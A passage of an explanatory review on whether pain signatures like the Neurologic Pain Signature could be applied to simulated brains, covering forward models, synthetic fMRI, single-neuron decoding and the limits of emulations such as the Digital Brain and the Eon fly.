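The NPS gives weights to changes in blood oxygen. Duff and colleagues could record this signal in newborns by putting them in a scanner, but a simulated brain can't be scanned. A simulation records when each neuron fired (its spikes) and the voltage across its membrane. Before calculating an NPS score, researchers would have to use a set of equations, called a forward model, to work out what a scanner would have recorded if real blood vessels had supplied the simulated neurons.

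Converting the simulation's spikes into fMRI images discards most of what the simulation recorded. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du et al., 2022) describes the Digital Brain, a simulation of 86 billion neurons. An average voxel in its cortex contains about 830,000 neurons, and the forward model reduces all their spikes to one value per image, with one image every 0.8 seconds. The only good reason to accept this loss is that researchers have tested the NPS against people's reports of pain, and nobody has done the same for a whole-brain map of individual neurons.

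### From spikes to a pain score

The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the neural quantity that will drive blood flow, such as the neurons' firing rate or the current through their synapses.
2. Average it over the neurons in each voxel and express it as a change from a baseline.
3. Use the balloon model to calculate a signal that widens the blood vessels, then blood flow, then blood volume and deoxyhaemoglobin (haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen), and finally the BOLD signal.
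4. Sample the result as often as a scanner would, on a similar grid of voxels.
5. Align the images with the standard adult brain, so that each voxel has a weight.
6. Measure how much each voxel's signal differs between the painful stimulus and rest.
7. Multiply the differences by the weights and add them up.

The baseline in step 2 matters because neurons also fire at rest, but the balloon model treats an input of zero as rest. Maith, Dinkelbach and colleagues (2022), in *BOLD Monitoring in the Neural Simulator ANNarchy*, ran a small simulated circuit with and without the baseline correction. Without it, the resting BOLD signal settled above zero and the response to a brief stimulus was much less pronounced.

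Maith and colleagues took the baseline from the first few seconds of the simulation. If an emulation were in pain from the start, the baseline would include that pain, and subtracting the baseline would remove it from the score. Studies of chronic pain in people face much the same difficulty. With an emulation, unlike a patient, researchers could run a second copy with the signals from injury-detecting nerves switched off and use that copy as the baseline. This would work for pain that starts in the body, but not for pain that arises within the brain.

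### The balloon model

The balloon model gets its name from the way it treats veins, which swell when more blood flows in. Buxton and others designed it to connect blood flow with the BOLD signal, and Friston and others later added the step from neural activity to blood flow. Novelli, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum‐Phase Property of the Hemodynamic Response Function, and Implications for Granger Causality*, give the version that a standard software package for brain imaging uses by default:

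ds/dt = u − κs − γ(f − 1)

df/dt = s

τ dv/dt = f − v^(1/α)

τ dq/dt = f [1 − (1 − E₀)^(1/f)] / E₀ − v^(1/α) q/v

y = V₀ [k₁(1 − q) + k₂(1 − q/v) + k₃(1 − v)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Default value |
|---|---|---|
| u | Neural activity, relative to rest | Comes from the simulation |
| s | Vasodilatory signal, which widens the vessels | 0 at rest |
| f | Blood flow, relative to rest | 1 at rest |
| v | Volume of blood in the veins, relative to rest | 1 at rest |
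| q | Deoxyhaemoglobin in the veins, relative to rest | 1 at rest |
| y | Change in the BOLD signal | 0 at rest |
| κ | How fast the vasodilatory signal fades | 0.64 |
| γ | How strongly extra blood flow suppresses that signal | 0.32 |
| τ | Average time blood takes to pass through the veins | 2 seconds |
| α | Stiffness of the veins | 0.32 |
| E₀ | Share of the blood's oxygen that tissue extracts at rest | 0.4 |
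| V₀ | Share of the tissue's volume taken up by venous blood at rest | 0.04 |
| k₁, k₂, k₃ | Constants that depend on the scanner and the tissue | 2.77, 0.51, −0.28 |

Neural activity raises s, and blood flow increases while s is positive. The two subtracted terms in the first equation bring s back down, so after a burst of activity the flow overshoots and undershoots before it settles. The veins swell because blood at first arrives faster than it leaves, but they drain faster as they fill. With the default stiffness, a vein that is 10% fuller empties about 35% faster. The expression in square brackets in the fourth equation is the share of oxygen that the tissue extracts. This share falls as blood flows faster, so q falls and y rises.

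With the default values, a steady neural input of u = 0.128 eventually raises blood flow by 40%, blood volume by 11% and oxygen consumption by 7%. Deoxyhaemoglobin falls by 15%, and the BOLD signal rises by 2.3%. An input a quarter as large raises the signal by 0.65%, so quadrupling the input multiplies the rise by only about 3.5.

Some of these values vary a great deal between people and brain regions. Novelli and colleagues list κ, τ and a ratio that determines k₂ and k₃ as parameters that researchers must estimate from each dataset. They also describe a newer version of the model that drops the feedback from blood flow to s because experiments contradict it. In a living patient, τ describes real veins, so an estimate of it can be wrong. An emulation has no veins, so its builders must either copy values estimated from the original person's scans or use the defaults. Any score would then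 depend partly on that choice.

The model also ties oxygen extraction to blood flow. In its steady state, BOLD and oxygen consumption always rise and fall together, an assumption Epp and colleagues challenged. In the voxels where they found the two moving in opposite directions, the tissue met its oxygen needs mainly by changing how much oxygen it extracted, not how much blood it received. Their estimates of oxygen consumption varied so much between people that the direction of change is uncertain for most voxels, so their 40% figure is probably too high. The mismatch is better supported where the BOLD signal falls. This is a problem for the NPS because its negative weights turn falls in the signal into higher pain scores.

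### Synaptic input or spiking

The balloon model doesn't specify which neural quantity u stands for. A neuron receives input through its synapses and sends output as spikes, and the two can change by different amounts.

Most of the evidence suggests that the BOLD signal reflects synaptic input more than spikes. *Astrocytes*, a review of the role of star-shaped support cells in brain imaging, describes a 2001 experiment by Logothetis and others that combined fMRI with electrical recordings in monkeys. The BOLD signal followed local field potentials, which mainly reflect a region's input and internal processing, more closely than it followed spikes. According to Koc and colleagues, experimenters have also suppressed spiking without changing the BOLD signal, which suggests that spikes account for only a small part of the energy use behind the signal.

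*Neurophysiological, metabolic and cellular compartments that drive neurovascular coupling and neuroimaging signals* describes a more direct test in the hippocampus. Researchers electrically stimulated a pathway until its synapses became stronger. The BOLD response and the synaptic response grew by similar amounts, while spiking grew two to three times as much. In a few experiments, spiking doubled or tripled while the synaptic response stayed the same, and the BOLD response hardly changed. These few results were unpublished, but they are better evidence than a correlation of whether BOLD follows synaptic activity or spiking.

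By contrast, *Astrocytes* cites Lee and others, who used light to activate neurons in rodents and found that spiking predicted the BOLD signal as well as field potentials did. The studies differed in species, brain region and whether the animals were awake. Spikes also cause synaptic currents in neighbouring neurons, so a voxel two or three millimetres wide contains both.

Researchers have not agreed on which measure of simulated neural activity to convert into an fMRI signal. Lu and colleagues use firing rates. *TVB C++*, which describes a faster version of a popular simulator, uses only the firing rate of excitatory neurons, which it multiplies by 0.5 before adding 3. *Embedding Task-Based Neural Models into a Connectome-Based Model of the Cerebral Cortex* uses synaptic activity.

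Maith and colleagues compared several ways to calculate a BOLD signal from the same simulated circuit, which had four excitatory neurons for every inhibitory one. They made the circuit's input neurons fire five times faster for a tenth of a second. Total synaptic activity, excitatory synaptic activity and firing rate all produced BOLD responses of almost the same shape, but the response based on firing rate was the largest. When they used separate neural quantities to drive blood flow and oxygen consumption, the BOLD signal dipped much more strongly before it rose. They didn't compare any of these responses with real scans, so the experiment can't show which method is right. But since the choice of method changes the BOLD signal, it could also change a pain score even when the simulated neurons behave the same way.

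### A toy example

Suppose a toy brain has three voxels with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3. Painful heat produces activity of (2, 1, −1) and harmless warmth produces (1, 0.5, 0). The scores are:

pain: 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + (−0.3) × (−1) = 1.7

warmth: 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + (−0.3) × 0 = 0.7

With a cutoff of 1.40, the value from the first NPS study, the marker correctly flags only the pain.

Suppose the forward model multiplies every BOLD response by a vascular gain, as V₀ does in the balloon model. Lowering V₀ from 0.04 to 0.032 gives a gain of 0.8, which reduces the pain score to 1.36, and the marker fails to detect the pain. Raising V₀ to 0.084 gives a gain of 2.1, which increases the warmth score to 1.47, and the marker wrongly classifies warmth as pain. Neither change affects what the simulated neurons do. In this example the cutoff works only for gains between 0.82 and 2. The right cutoff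 also depends on the scanner, so the researchers would also have to choose which scanner to imitate.

Pain still ranks higher when the gain changes, because both scores are multiplied by the same number. It scores 1.36 against 0.56 at the lower gain and 3.57 against 1.47 at the higher one. Forced-choice comparisons therefore suit a simulation much better than a cutoff does. They are also easier to run on a simulation than on a patient, since researchers can rerun the same emulation with the same vascular settings and a harmless stimulus. As with people, the comparison would show only which of two states looked more painful.

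Even the ranking can fail if the gain differs between voxels. Suppose a loud noise produces activity of (1, 2, 0), which scores 1.3 and ranks below pain. If the three voxels have gains of 0.5, 2 and 1, the noise scores 1.85 and pain only 1.6. Real brains have this problem too. Samira Epp, who led the study of oxygen consumption, warns in a doctoral thesis that the size of a BOLD response can't be used to compare neural activity between regions of one brain, let alone between people.

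Researchers could calibrate the gains by scanning the original person during painful heat and adjusting the forward model until the emulation's images matched the person's scans. This would probably improve the cutoff. But a high score for the same kind of heat would then be weak evidence of pain in the emulation, because the researchers would have adjusted the forward model to produce it.

### Simulations that already produce synthetic scans

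Several large simulations already carry out the first three or four steps. The best established is The Virtual Brain (Sanz Leon, Knock and colleagues, *The Virtual Brain*, 2013), a software platform designed to produce synthetic fMRI as well as electrical and magnetic recordings. *Virtual Brain Inference (VBI), a flexible and integrative toolkit* explains how researchers build such a model. They divide a brain scan into regions, use a few equations to describe the average behaviour of the neurons in each, and connect the regions using a type of MRI that traces nerve fibres.

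These models have no individual neurons, and each region has a single BOLD signal. That is a serious limitation for the NPS. If every voxel in region r has the same activity xᵣ, the score reduces to:

S = Σᵣ xᵣWᵣ

where Wᵣ is the sum of all the weights in that region. A region whose positive and negative weights cancel out would add nothing to the score, however active it was. The 2013 tests separated pain from romantic rejection using the pattern of activity within single regions, and a model of this kind has no such pattern.

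Researchers usually fit these models to resting scans. *Virtual brain simulations reveal network-specific parameters in neurodegenerative dementias* tuned four parameters for each of six brain networks until activity in the simulated regions rose and fell together roughly as it did in the real ones. A model could pass this test and still respond to a burn very differently from a person, because the resting scans don't include responses to painful stimuli.

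The Digital Twin Brain simulates individual neurons. *Optimal signal transmission and timescale diversity in a model of human brain* (2024) used a small version with 9.45 million neurons in 378 regions, and adjusted the current entering each region until that region's synthetic BOLD signal followed a real one. The final description of the full-sized version, the Digital Brain, appeared in a journal in 2024. Lu and colleagues based it on scans of a member of their team. The number of neurons in each voxel depends on how much grey matter the scans showed there, and the connections between voxels depend on the nerve fibres traced from the scans.

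The table shows the average correlation between the synthetic signal and the real one.

| Condition | Part of the brain | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | All voxels | 0.93 |
| Rating pictures | Primary visual area | 0.98 |
| Rating pictures | Whole brain | 0.53 |
| Rating pictures | Cerebellum | 0.79 |
| Rating pictures | Subcortex | 0.37 |
| Rating pictures | Brainstem | 0.35 |

The two highest figures measure how closely the simulation follows a scan when it is fitted to that scan. At rest, an algorithm kept adjusting the strength of the synapses in each voxel to track the real signal. During the picture task, it adjusted the current entering the primary visual area instead. Only the signals elsewhere in the brain during the task were predictions, and they are the relevant ones for a pain score. Zanichelli and colleagues quote a higher figure of 0.75 for this task, but it comes from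 the 2023 preprint *Digital Twin Brain* and covers only the cortex.

The fit was worst in the brainstem and the subcortex, which includes the thalamus. This is discouraging because the NPS relies heavily on the thalamus. A correlation of 0.37 means the simulation accounts for about 14% of the variation in the real signal. Regions with more connections to the visual area tended to fit better, so a simulation driven from a pain-related region might fit the subcortex better.

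Delivering a painful stimulus would be difficult in any case, because the Digital Brain has no skin or spinal cord. It has no eyes either, so Lu and colleagues simulated visual input by inferring, from the real BOLD signal in the visual area, the current that would have produced it. If researchers did the same in the thalamus with a scan of someone being burned, the thalamic part of the synthetic image would largely be a copy of the real scan. They would have to exclude that part, and the classifier's weights for it, from the score.

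Simulating more synapses has not solved the problem. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many synapses as the Digital Brain. They show spikes from 5,638 neurons in the primary somatosensory cortex but do not compare the simulation with BOLD data. They acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and fMRI signals, and expect better models of blood flow to help close it. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the simulated activity itself, which no model for converting that activity into fMRI signals can correct.

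Realistic synthetic scans don't require simulated neurons. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) describes TRIBE v2, an AI model that predicts a person's fMRI response directly from what the person sees, hears or reads. When it was given the pictures from standard vision experiments, each for one second, its predicted scans reproduced a range of known findings, and it did the same for language. If TRIBE v2 produced a scan that scored high on a pain or emotion signature, the natural conclusion would be that a person in that situation would probably score high too. A synthetic BOLD image can therefore resemble that of someone in pain even when the system that produced it has nothing like the neural activity behind pain. The case that an emulation suffers would have to rest mainly on how faithfully it copied that activity, and the score could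 add only a little.

### The closest precedent

No one appears to have run the NPS or any other pain signature on a simulated brain. In the closest experiment, Lu and colleagues tested a pleasantness decoder on the Digital Brain, which copies the brain of one of the paper's authors. That author looked at 30 pictures in a scanner, each for three seconds, and rated from 0 to 10 how pleasant they felt. The team trained a linear decoder on these real scans using the LASSO, which the NPS also uses, and then applied it to the synthetic scans. Its predictions correlated at 0.575 with the author's ratings.

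This shows that the pipeline can work technically and that a decoder trained on real BOLD images can extract meaningful information from synthetic ones. The size of the correlation is less certain than Lu and colleagues suggest. Their 95% confidence interval is 0.44 to 0.69, but the usual formula for 30 ratings gives 0.27 to 0.77. The 2023 preprint reported a correlation of 0.655 after dropping the first two trials, in which the simulation had tracked the real signal poorly.

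The decoder also had an easier task than a pain signature would. It apparently learned from the same 30 trials whose visual signals drove the simulation, so the synthetic scans only had to resemble the real ones closely enough for the decoder to recognise them. A stronger test would use new pictures. Testing the NPS would be harder still, because its weights come from other people's brains and an emulation might be exposed to things that its original never experienced in a scanner.

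The computing required would limit such tests for now. The Digital Brain took 65 to 119 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity on 14,012 graphics processors. At that speed, twelve painful and twelve warm trials would take 13 to 24 hours if each lasted 30 seconds, which is long enough for the BOLD signal to settle before the next trial.

### Emulated mice and flies

The first complete brain emulations will probably be of small animals, such as fruit flies or larval zebrafish. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported estimates that scientists could emulate the whole brain of either animal within three to eight years, while a human emulation is probably a few decades away. Researchers have so far modelled parts of the mouse brain, such as a column of 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex.

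For an animal, the pipeline fails at step 5. Duff and colleagues could align newborn brains with the adult map because both have the same regions in the same arrangement, but stretching cannot turn a mouse's small, smooth cortex into a folded human one. A mouse brain is about half a cubic centimetre, so it would fill fewer than 20 voxels of the size used in many human studies. Scanners for small animals use much smaller voxels, but the NPS has no weights at that scale.

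Researchers could instead match regions by name, pairing a mouse's insula with a human's. This would reduce each region to one value, as in The Virtual Brain, and lose the pattern within it. Researchers would also have to assume that regions with the same name have the same function in both species. Some regions with negative weights, such as the posterior cingulate cortex, may have no close counterpart in a mouse.

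A fly is a more extreme case. Its brain has about 140,000 neurons, a sixth as many as one cortical voxel of the Digital Brain. It has no cortex, insula or thalamus to align with the human map. Air-filled tubes carry oxygen to its tissues, so the balloon model would describe blood vessels that even the living fly doesn't have.

A new signature trained on mice would avoid the alignment problem, but mice can't rate their pain. Researchers would have to train it on stimulus strength or the animal's behaviour, so it might detect only nociception. If they had to train a new signature anyway, they would have little reason to convert the emulation's activity into a BOLD signal.

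## Reading pain from simulated neurons directly

Researchers who skip the forward model, which turns simulated spikes into a synthetic scan, can give a classifier one weight per neuron instead of one per voxel. The classifier can then distinguish brain states that look identical in a scan. Researchers can also experiment on the neurons that produce a high score, which they can rarely do in a patient.

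### Many cellular states behind one voxel

Leaving blood flow aside, a voxel's value is roughly the average activity of its neurons:

x = (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the activity of neuron i and N is the number of neurons. This is one equation with N unknowns, so we can't tell from x which neurons are active. If a tiny voxel holds 1,000 neurons and 100 are firing, its value is the same whichever 100 they are, and there are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ ways to choose them. Most of these combinations would never occur in a living brain, because connected neurons tend to fire together. But the voxel's value is a poor guide to pain if even two states that do occur, one painful and one not, have the same average.

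If a voxel contains four neurons, and pain activates the first two while sugar water activates the other two, the voxel's average activity is 0.5 in both cases. A classifier with a separate weight for each neuron (1, 1, −1 and −1) scores pain at 2 and sugar water at −2. A voxel classifier has to weight all four neurons equally, so it gives pain and sugar water the same score.

Part of the mouse amygdala resembles this toy case. *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain* (Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings of individual neurons there in nine mice, made with miniature microscopes. Painfully hot water on a paw activated 15% of the neurons, and drinking sugar water activated 18%. The two groups overlapped only partly, and their cells were intermingled. If every responding neuron counted equally, a voxel there would respond slightly more to the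 sugar water than to the hot water. A classifier that used the individual neurons could distinguish painful stimuli with high accuracy from those that were pleasant, harmless or unpleasant in other ways.

### Cells that may make pain unpleasant

About a quarter of the neurons that Corder and colleagues recorded responded to painful heat, painful cold or a pinprick. Many of these also responded to other unpleasant events, such as a bitter taste, a loud noise or a puff of air in the face. About 6% of all the recorded neurons responded only to the heat, cold or pinprick.

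To find out what these cells do, the researchers genetically modified neurons that were active during pinpricks so that a drug would silence them. Mice with the silenced neurons still noticed painful stimuli and pulled their paws away, but they attended to the paw less and made less effort to escape. They also entered the painfully hot and painfully cold ends of a track more often and stayed there longer. The drug did not change their behaviour in a standard test of anxiety or reduce their liking for sugar water.

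The researchers also injured a nerve in some of the mice, which made even a light touch unpleasant. The same touch now activated far more of the pain-responsive neurons, so their activity doesn't depend only on the strength of a stimulus. When the researchers silenced the neurons that responded to touch in injured mice, the mice still pulled away from the touch. But they showed almost no preference between a cold chamber and a comfortable one, whereas other injured mice strongly avoided the cold.

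This is better evidence of a link to unpleasantness than a brain scan can provide, because silencing the cells changed the behaviour. But the silenced cells probably included many that also respond to other unpleasant events, so the pain-only 6% may not be responsible for the effect. The result also may not apply to people, since Roger, the patient who had lost both amygdalas, still found ice-cold water extremely unpleasant.

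Other candidates are in the anterior cingulate. *Dissecting the Neural Circuitry for Pain Modulation and Chronic Pain* reports that inhibiting neurons there made nerve injuries less aversive to rodents, and that destroying the region prevented signs of anxiety and depression after an injury without reducing the animals' sensitivity to touch. However, activating inhibitory neurons in the same region reduced pain itself, so the region's role isn't limited to unpleasantness. *The role of endogenous opioid neuropeptides in neurostimulation-driven analgesia* describes early recordings from patients undergoing cingulate surgery, in which single neurons responded to painful heat and pressure but not to harmless stimuli.

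Sensation and distress may also involve different cells within a single small structure. *Distinct parafascicular neuronal ensembles mediate the sensory and affective dimensions of trigeminal neuralgia*, a study of severe facial pain, identified two groups of neurons in one nucleus of the mouse thalamus. One group was involved in nociception, and the other, which became active later, was involved in pain-related anxiety. The researchers also found two genes that mark the anxiety neurons. If an emulation's builders had recorded which genes each cell used, they could look for the equivalent cells without first observing their activity.

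### Recordings from inside the human brain

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in a patient's brain to treat pain or to find the source of epileptic seizures. These electrodes avoid the uncertainty of inferring neural activity from blood flow, but each contact usually picks up the combined electrical activity of many nearby neurons.

Shirvalkar, Prosky and colleagues (2023), in *First-in-human prediction of chronic pain state using intracranial neural biomarkers*, recorded activity in the anterior cingulate and orbitofrontal cortex of four people with chronic nerve pain. Over three to six months, the patients rated their pain several times a day while recording their brain activity. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each patient to tell from the recordings whether a rating was above or below that patient's median.

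Three newer studies used similar methods. *Naturalistic acute pain states decoded from neural and facial dynamics* (Huang, Gopal and colleagues, 2025) studied epilepsy patients whose pain came mostly from the surgery to implant their electrodes. *PAINDECOG* (Sidharth, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) also studied epilepsy patients in hospital. *Decoding Chronic Pain States from Distributed Intracranial Recordings* (Saal, Khambhati and colleagues, 2026) returned to chronic nerve pain, with electrodes in dozens of brain structures. The table gives accuracy or the area under the curve (AUC). AUC here is the chance of ranking a moment of high pain above one of low pain, so guessing scores 0.5.

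| Study | Patients | Type of pain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirvalkar and colleagues | 4 | Chronic | Best AUC for each patient: 0.67 to 0.85 |
| Huang and colleagues | 12 | Acute | Average AUC 0.70, accuracy 66% |
| Sidharth and colleagues | 3 | Acute | Accuracy 40% to 76%, mostly near chance |
| Saal and colleagues | 6 | Chronic | Median AUC 0.72, above chance in five patients |

The 76% is the best result from 27 combinations of method and pain threshold that Sidharth and colleagues tried on one patient, so it is probably too high. They also collected data from a fourth patient but left that person out of the main analysis because their data lacked high pain ratings.

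These results are well below the near-perfect accuracies for the Neurologic Pain Signature, but the task was harder because the pain rose and fell by itself and the electrodes covered only a small part of the brain. An emulation would remove the limit on coverage.

In the 2023 study, the classifiers' sensitivity ranged from 62% to 84% and their specificity from 56% to 82%. The patients' average pain rating was 7.8 out of 10, so a "low" rating usually meant less severe pain rather than comfort. The specificity figures therefore can't show how often the classifiers would give a false positive in someone who felt no pain. Shirvalkar and colleagues also report that 83% to 93% of positive readings were correct. If high and low ratings had been equally common, even the best sensitivity and specificity together would have given only 82%, so the higher figures probably reflect a majority of "high"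 ratings.

According to the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences, Shirvalkar told reporters that the main aim was to guide treatment rather than to provide a yes-or-no test for pain. A device that stimulates the brain when a particular patient's pain worsens doesn't need to recognise pain in other people.

The brain activity that predicted pain varied a great deal between patients in both studies of chronic pain, so a classifier trained on one person is a poor choice for an emulation of someone else. It would make more sense to train the classifier on a patient's own recordings and apply it to an emulation of that patient, calculating what the same electrodes would record there. The predictive activity also varied with the type of pain. When Shirvalkar and colleagues applied painful heat, a classifier trained on chronic pain worked in only one patient.

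Saal and colleagues found that part of the predictive activity was concentrated in the salience network, a set of regions that respond to important events. So recording electrical activity directly doesn't remove the salience objection.

### Experiments that a simulation allows

Researchers could save the complete state of an emulation just before a painful stimulus and restart it from there as often as they liked. Every run would begin with the same memories and expectations, and with the same random noise if the researchers reused the random numbers. They could then change one thing and calculate its effect:

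effect = outcome with the change − outcome without it

In a living brain, researchers can observe only one of these two outcomes, so Corder and colleagues had to compare groups of mice, or the same mice at different times. Earlier trials can also affect later ones, as when repeated laser pulses produced smaller brain responses. Restarting the emulation removes both problems, but if emulations can suffer, every painful run may cause suffering.

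The simplest change would be to silence a group of neurons. If those neurons make pain unpleasant, an emulated mouse should still pull its paw away from something hot but no longer avoid it, and an emulated person should still report a strong burn but say that it doesn't bother them. Researchers could also activate the group without a burn, and silence an equal number of randomly chosen neurons to check whether any large disturbance would have the same effect. The silencing drug took about an hour to act in the mice, whereas researchers could silence exactly the cells they chose in a simulation, for a few milliseconds.

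A simulated painkiller would provide another test. *Morphine modulation of pain processing in medial and lateral pain pathways* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2009) found that morphine weakened the responses of single neurons to painful heat in four areas of the rat brain, including the anterior cingulate and the primary somatosensory cortex. If simulated morphine had no effect on a marker's score, either the marker or the simulation would probably be wrong. A lower score would be harder to interpret. Remifentanil, for example, lowered the Neurologic Pain Signature, but it would also have lowered a measure of nociception.

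A simulation could address this by limiting the drug to one region. *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions in the mesocorticolimbic reward system*, a review, describes experiments that suggest which region to choose. Injured rats learn to prefer a place where they have received pain relief. When researchers blocked opioid receptors in the front of the cingulate, the rats no longer developed this preference, although the pain-relieving treatment still reduced their sensitivity to touch. Activating the receptors there made injured rats prefer the place where they received the activation, without changing their reactions to touch or heat. In an emulated rat, a simulated opioid limited to this region should therefore lower a marker of unpleasantness but not change a marker of nociception.

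For this test, the builders must know which neurons have opioid receptors, and a map of the connections between neurons doesn't show that. An opioid's effect also depends on what the animal has learned. Perez, Mineur and colleagues (2025), in *An Anterior Cingulate Cortex Neuronal Ensemble Controls Contextual Opioid Analgesic Tolerance*, found that the opioid fentanyl suppressed cingulate neurons in mice that had never received opioids, but not in tolerant mice that were in the place where they expected the drug. An emulation of a long-term opioid user might therefore respond very little to the simulated drug, even if the marker was good.

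In Huang and colleagues' 12 patients, painkillers had no detectable effect on the classifier's output unless the patients also reported a change in their pain, though the sample was too small to rule out a small effect. A marker of felt pain should behave this way, changing with the patient's relief rather than with the dose.

### The microprocessor experiment

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether complete data and unlimited experiments are enough to explain how a system works. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip fully, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the standard methods of neuroscience gave the right answers. They recorded the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment while the chip started up three games: Donkey Kong, Space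 Invaders and Pitfall.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled the transistors in a simulated chip one at a time to see whether three video games would still run. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that the one game happened to need and the others didn't. A naive researcher might wrongly conclude that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

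Other methods were misleading too. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though these transistors had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in each area of the chip, which Jonas and Kording compare to a BOLD signal, had rhythms like a real brain's, but these were by-products of the computation. A method that looked for patterns across all the transistors found the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but it didn't show how the chip processes information.

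Like the Donkey Kong transistors, the cells that Corder and colleagues silenced might do a more general job, such as prioritising whatever needs an urgent response. They might seem specialised for pain because the researchers tested few other urgent situations. The normal results for anxiety and sugar water count somewhat against this, but they cover only a small part of what a mouse does. Researchers could test the idea further in an emulation by silencing the same cells during hunger, itching, fear and play.

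The experiment doesn't rule out every method. A chip differs from a brain in many ways, and Jonas and Kording acknowledge that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip perform one operation at a time. As Weiskopf argued about decoding, a classifier can predict well without explaining anything. One trained on the transistors could probably identify which of the three games was running, but that wouldn't guarantee that it could recognise a fourth.

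### Where the labels come from

A classifier that reads individual neurons has to learn from examples already labelled as painful or not. Shirvalkar's and Huang's teams got their labels from patients' ratings, so their classifiers are no more independent of self-report than the fMRI signatures are. Corder and colleagues relied on what they did to the mice and how the mice behaved. They interpret attending to a paw and trying to escape as signs of unpleasantness. This is reasonable, but anyone who thinks defensive reactions can occur without felt fear could argue that these behaviours can occur without felt unpleasantness.

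Nobody has recorded every neuron in a person who was also rating their pain, so there are no labelled human examples to train a decoder on. Even with such examples, the decoder's weights would not transfer between people, because neurons in one brain have no exact counterparts in another. There would also be far too few labels. Huang's patients gave an average of 58 ratings each, while a decoder for a human emulation would have to weight about 86 billion neurons. Replaying the same burn a thousand times wouldn't help, because every run would have the same label.

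An emulated person could rate thousands of different stimuli, which would solve the shortage. The classifier would then predict what the emulation says about its pain. But someone who doubts that the emulation feels anything will also doubt its ratings, so a classifier trained on them can't settle the question.

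## When simulated brain activity departs from biology

A signature is a fixed set of weights, so it returns a number for any input with the right number of values. The Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS) would give a pain score even to a photograph mapped onto the voxels of a brain image. When the input comes from a person in a scanner, it is at least activity that a human brain can produce. But if a simulation's synapses are too strong, or it lacks a chemical that real neurons depend on, its activity may be unlike anything in a living brain, and researchers couldn't tell this from the score alone.

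In the toy brain with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3, painful heat scored 1.7 and the cutoff was 1.40. A faulty simulation of this brain can score on either side of the cutoff for reasons unrelated to pain. If it crashes and all activity stops, there is no difference between stimulus and rest, so it scores 0 and appears comfortable. If a fault instead raises the activity of every voxel by 3, it scores 1.8, slightly more than painful heat did.

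A fault might also change whether an emulation suffers. For example, it could make the emulation's pain neurons fire when the original person would have been comfortable. A high score on a pain signature would then be wrong about the original person but might be right about the emulation, whose suffering is in question.

### The Eon fly

In March 2026 a company called Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. Its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest, and describes the work as joining existing models of the fly's brain and body. The two run in a loop:

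1. Events in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and converts their activity into instructions such as turning or grooming. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that descend from the brain to the body.
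4. The body carries out the instruction, which changes what the fly senses.

Every neuron in the brain model follows the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing when they reach a threshold. The strength of each connection is the number of synapses multiplied by a single constant for the whole brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the modellers chose the constant so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts reached about 80% of its maximum rate. With only this adjustment, 91% of the 164 predictions that experiments could check were correct. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the model, is a co-author of the Zanichelli report and a member of Eon's team.

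The 91% is impressive for a model with one adjustable parameter, but the tests mostly concerned feeding and grooming, so they don't show that the model would respond realistically to injury. Nobody has validated a pain marker for flies. The Eon fly is still useful because its makers describe what it lacks, and emulations of larger brains may well lack some of the same things. No published experiment appears to have measured how such gaps would change a pain score, so their effects have to be inferred from how the score is calculated.

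### Too much or too little inhibition

Excitatory neurons make others more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons make them less likely. If excitation is too strong in an emulation, ordinary stimuli will produce unusually large responses. Harmless warmth scored 0.7 in the toy brain, so slightly more than doubling the activity would push the score over the cutoff. An error in the simulated blood vessels could raise the score just as much without changing any neuron. When excitation is too strong, however, the neurons are more active, so the high score may not be a false alarm. An emulation with weak inhibition might find ordinary touch painful, as Corder and colleagues' mice seemed to after a nerve injury.

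Too much inhibition would usually lower the score. Whether this hides distress depends on which neurons stop firing. If they are the ones that make pain unpleasant, the low score could be correct. If they are mainly in the insula, where the NPS has some of its largest weights, the emulation might score low and still suffer. The same would probably have been true of Roger after he lost most of his insula.

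The fly model has a related fault, in that its neurons don't fire until something stimulates them. Zanichelli and colleagues note that no one has yet simulated a whole fly brain in which every neuron is at least as active as it would be spontaneously. A silent neuron can't become less active, but the NPS counts drops below the resting level in some regions as evidence of pain. In the toy brain, the third voxel would stay at 0 during the burn instead of falling to −1. The score would then be 1.4 instead of 1.7, too low to exceed the cutoff. In a human emulation with the same fault, the NPS would therefore tend to miss pain.

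### Runaway synchrony

Large groups of neurons sometimes fire together uncontrollably, as in an epileptic seizure. A marker that uses synthetic fMRI could miss this. If 1,000 neurons each fire ten times a second, their average activity over several seconds is the same whether they take turns or all fire at once. If the forward model uses average firing rates, an emulation whose seizure changes only the timing of firing would get a normal score.

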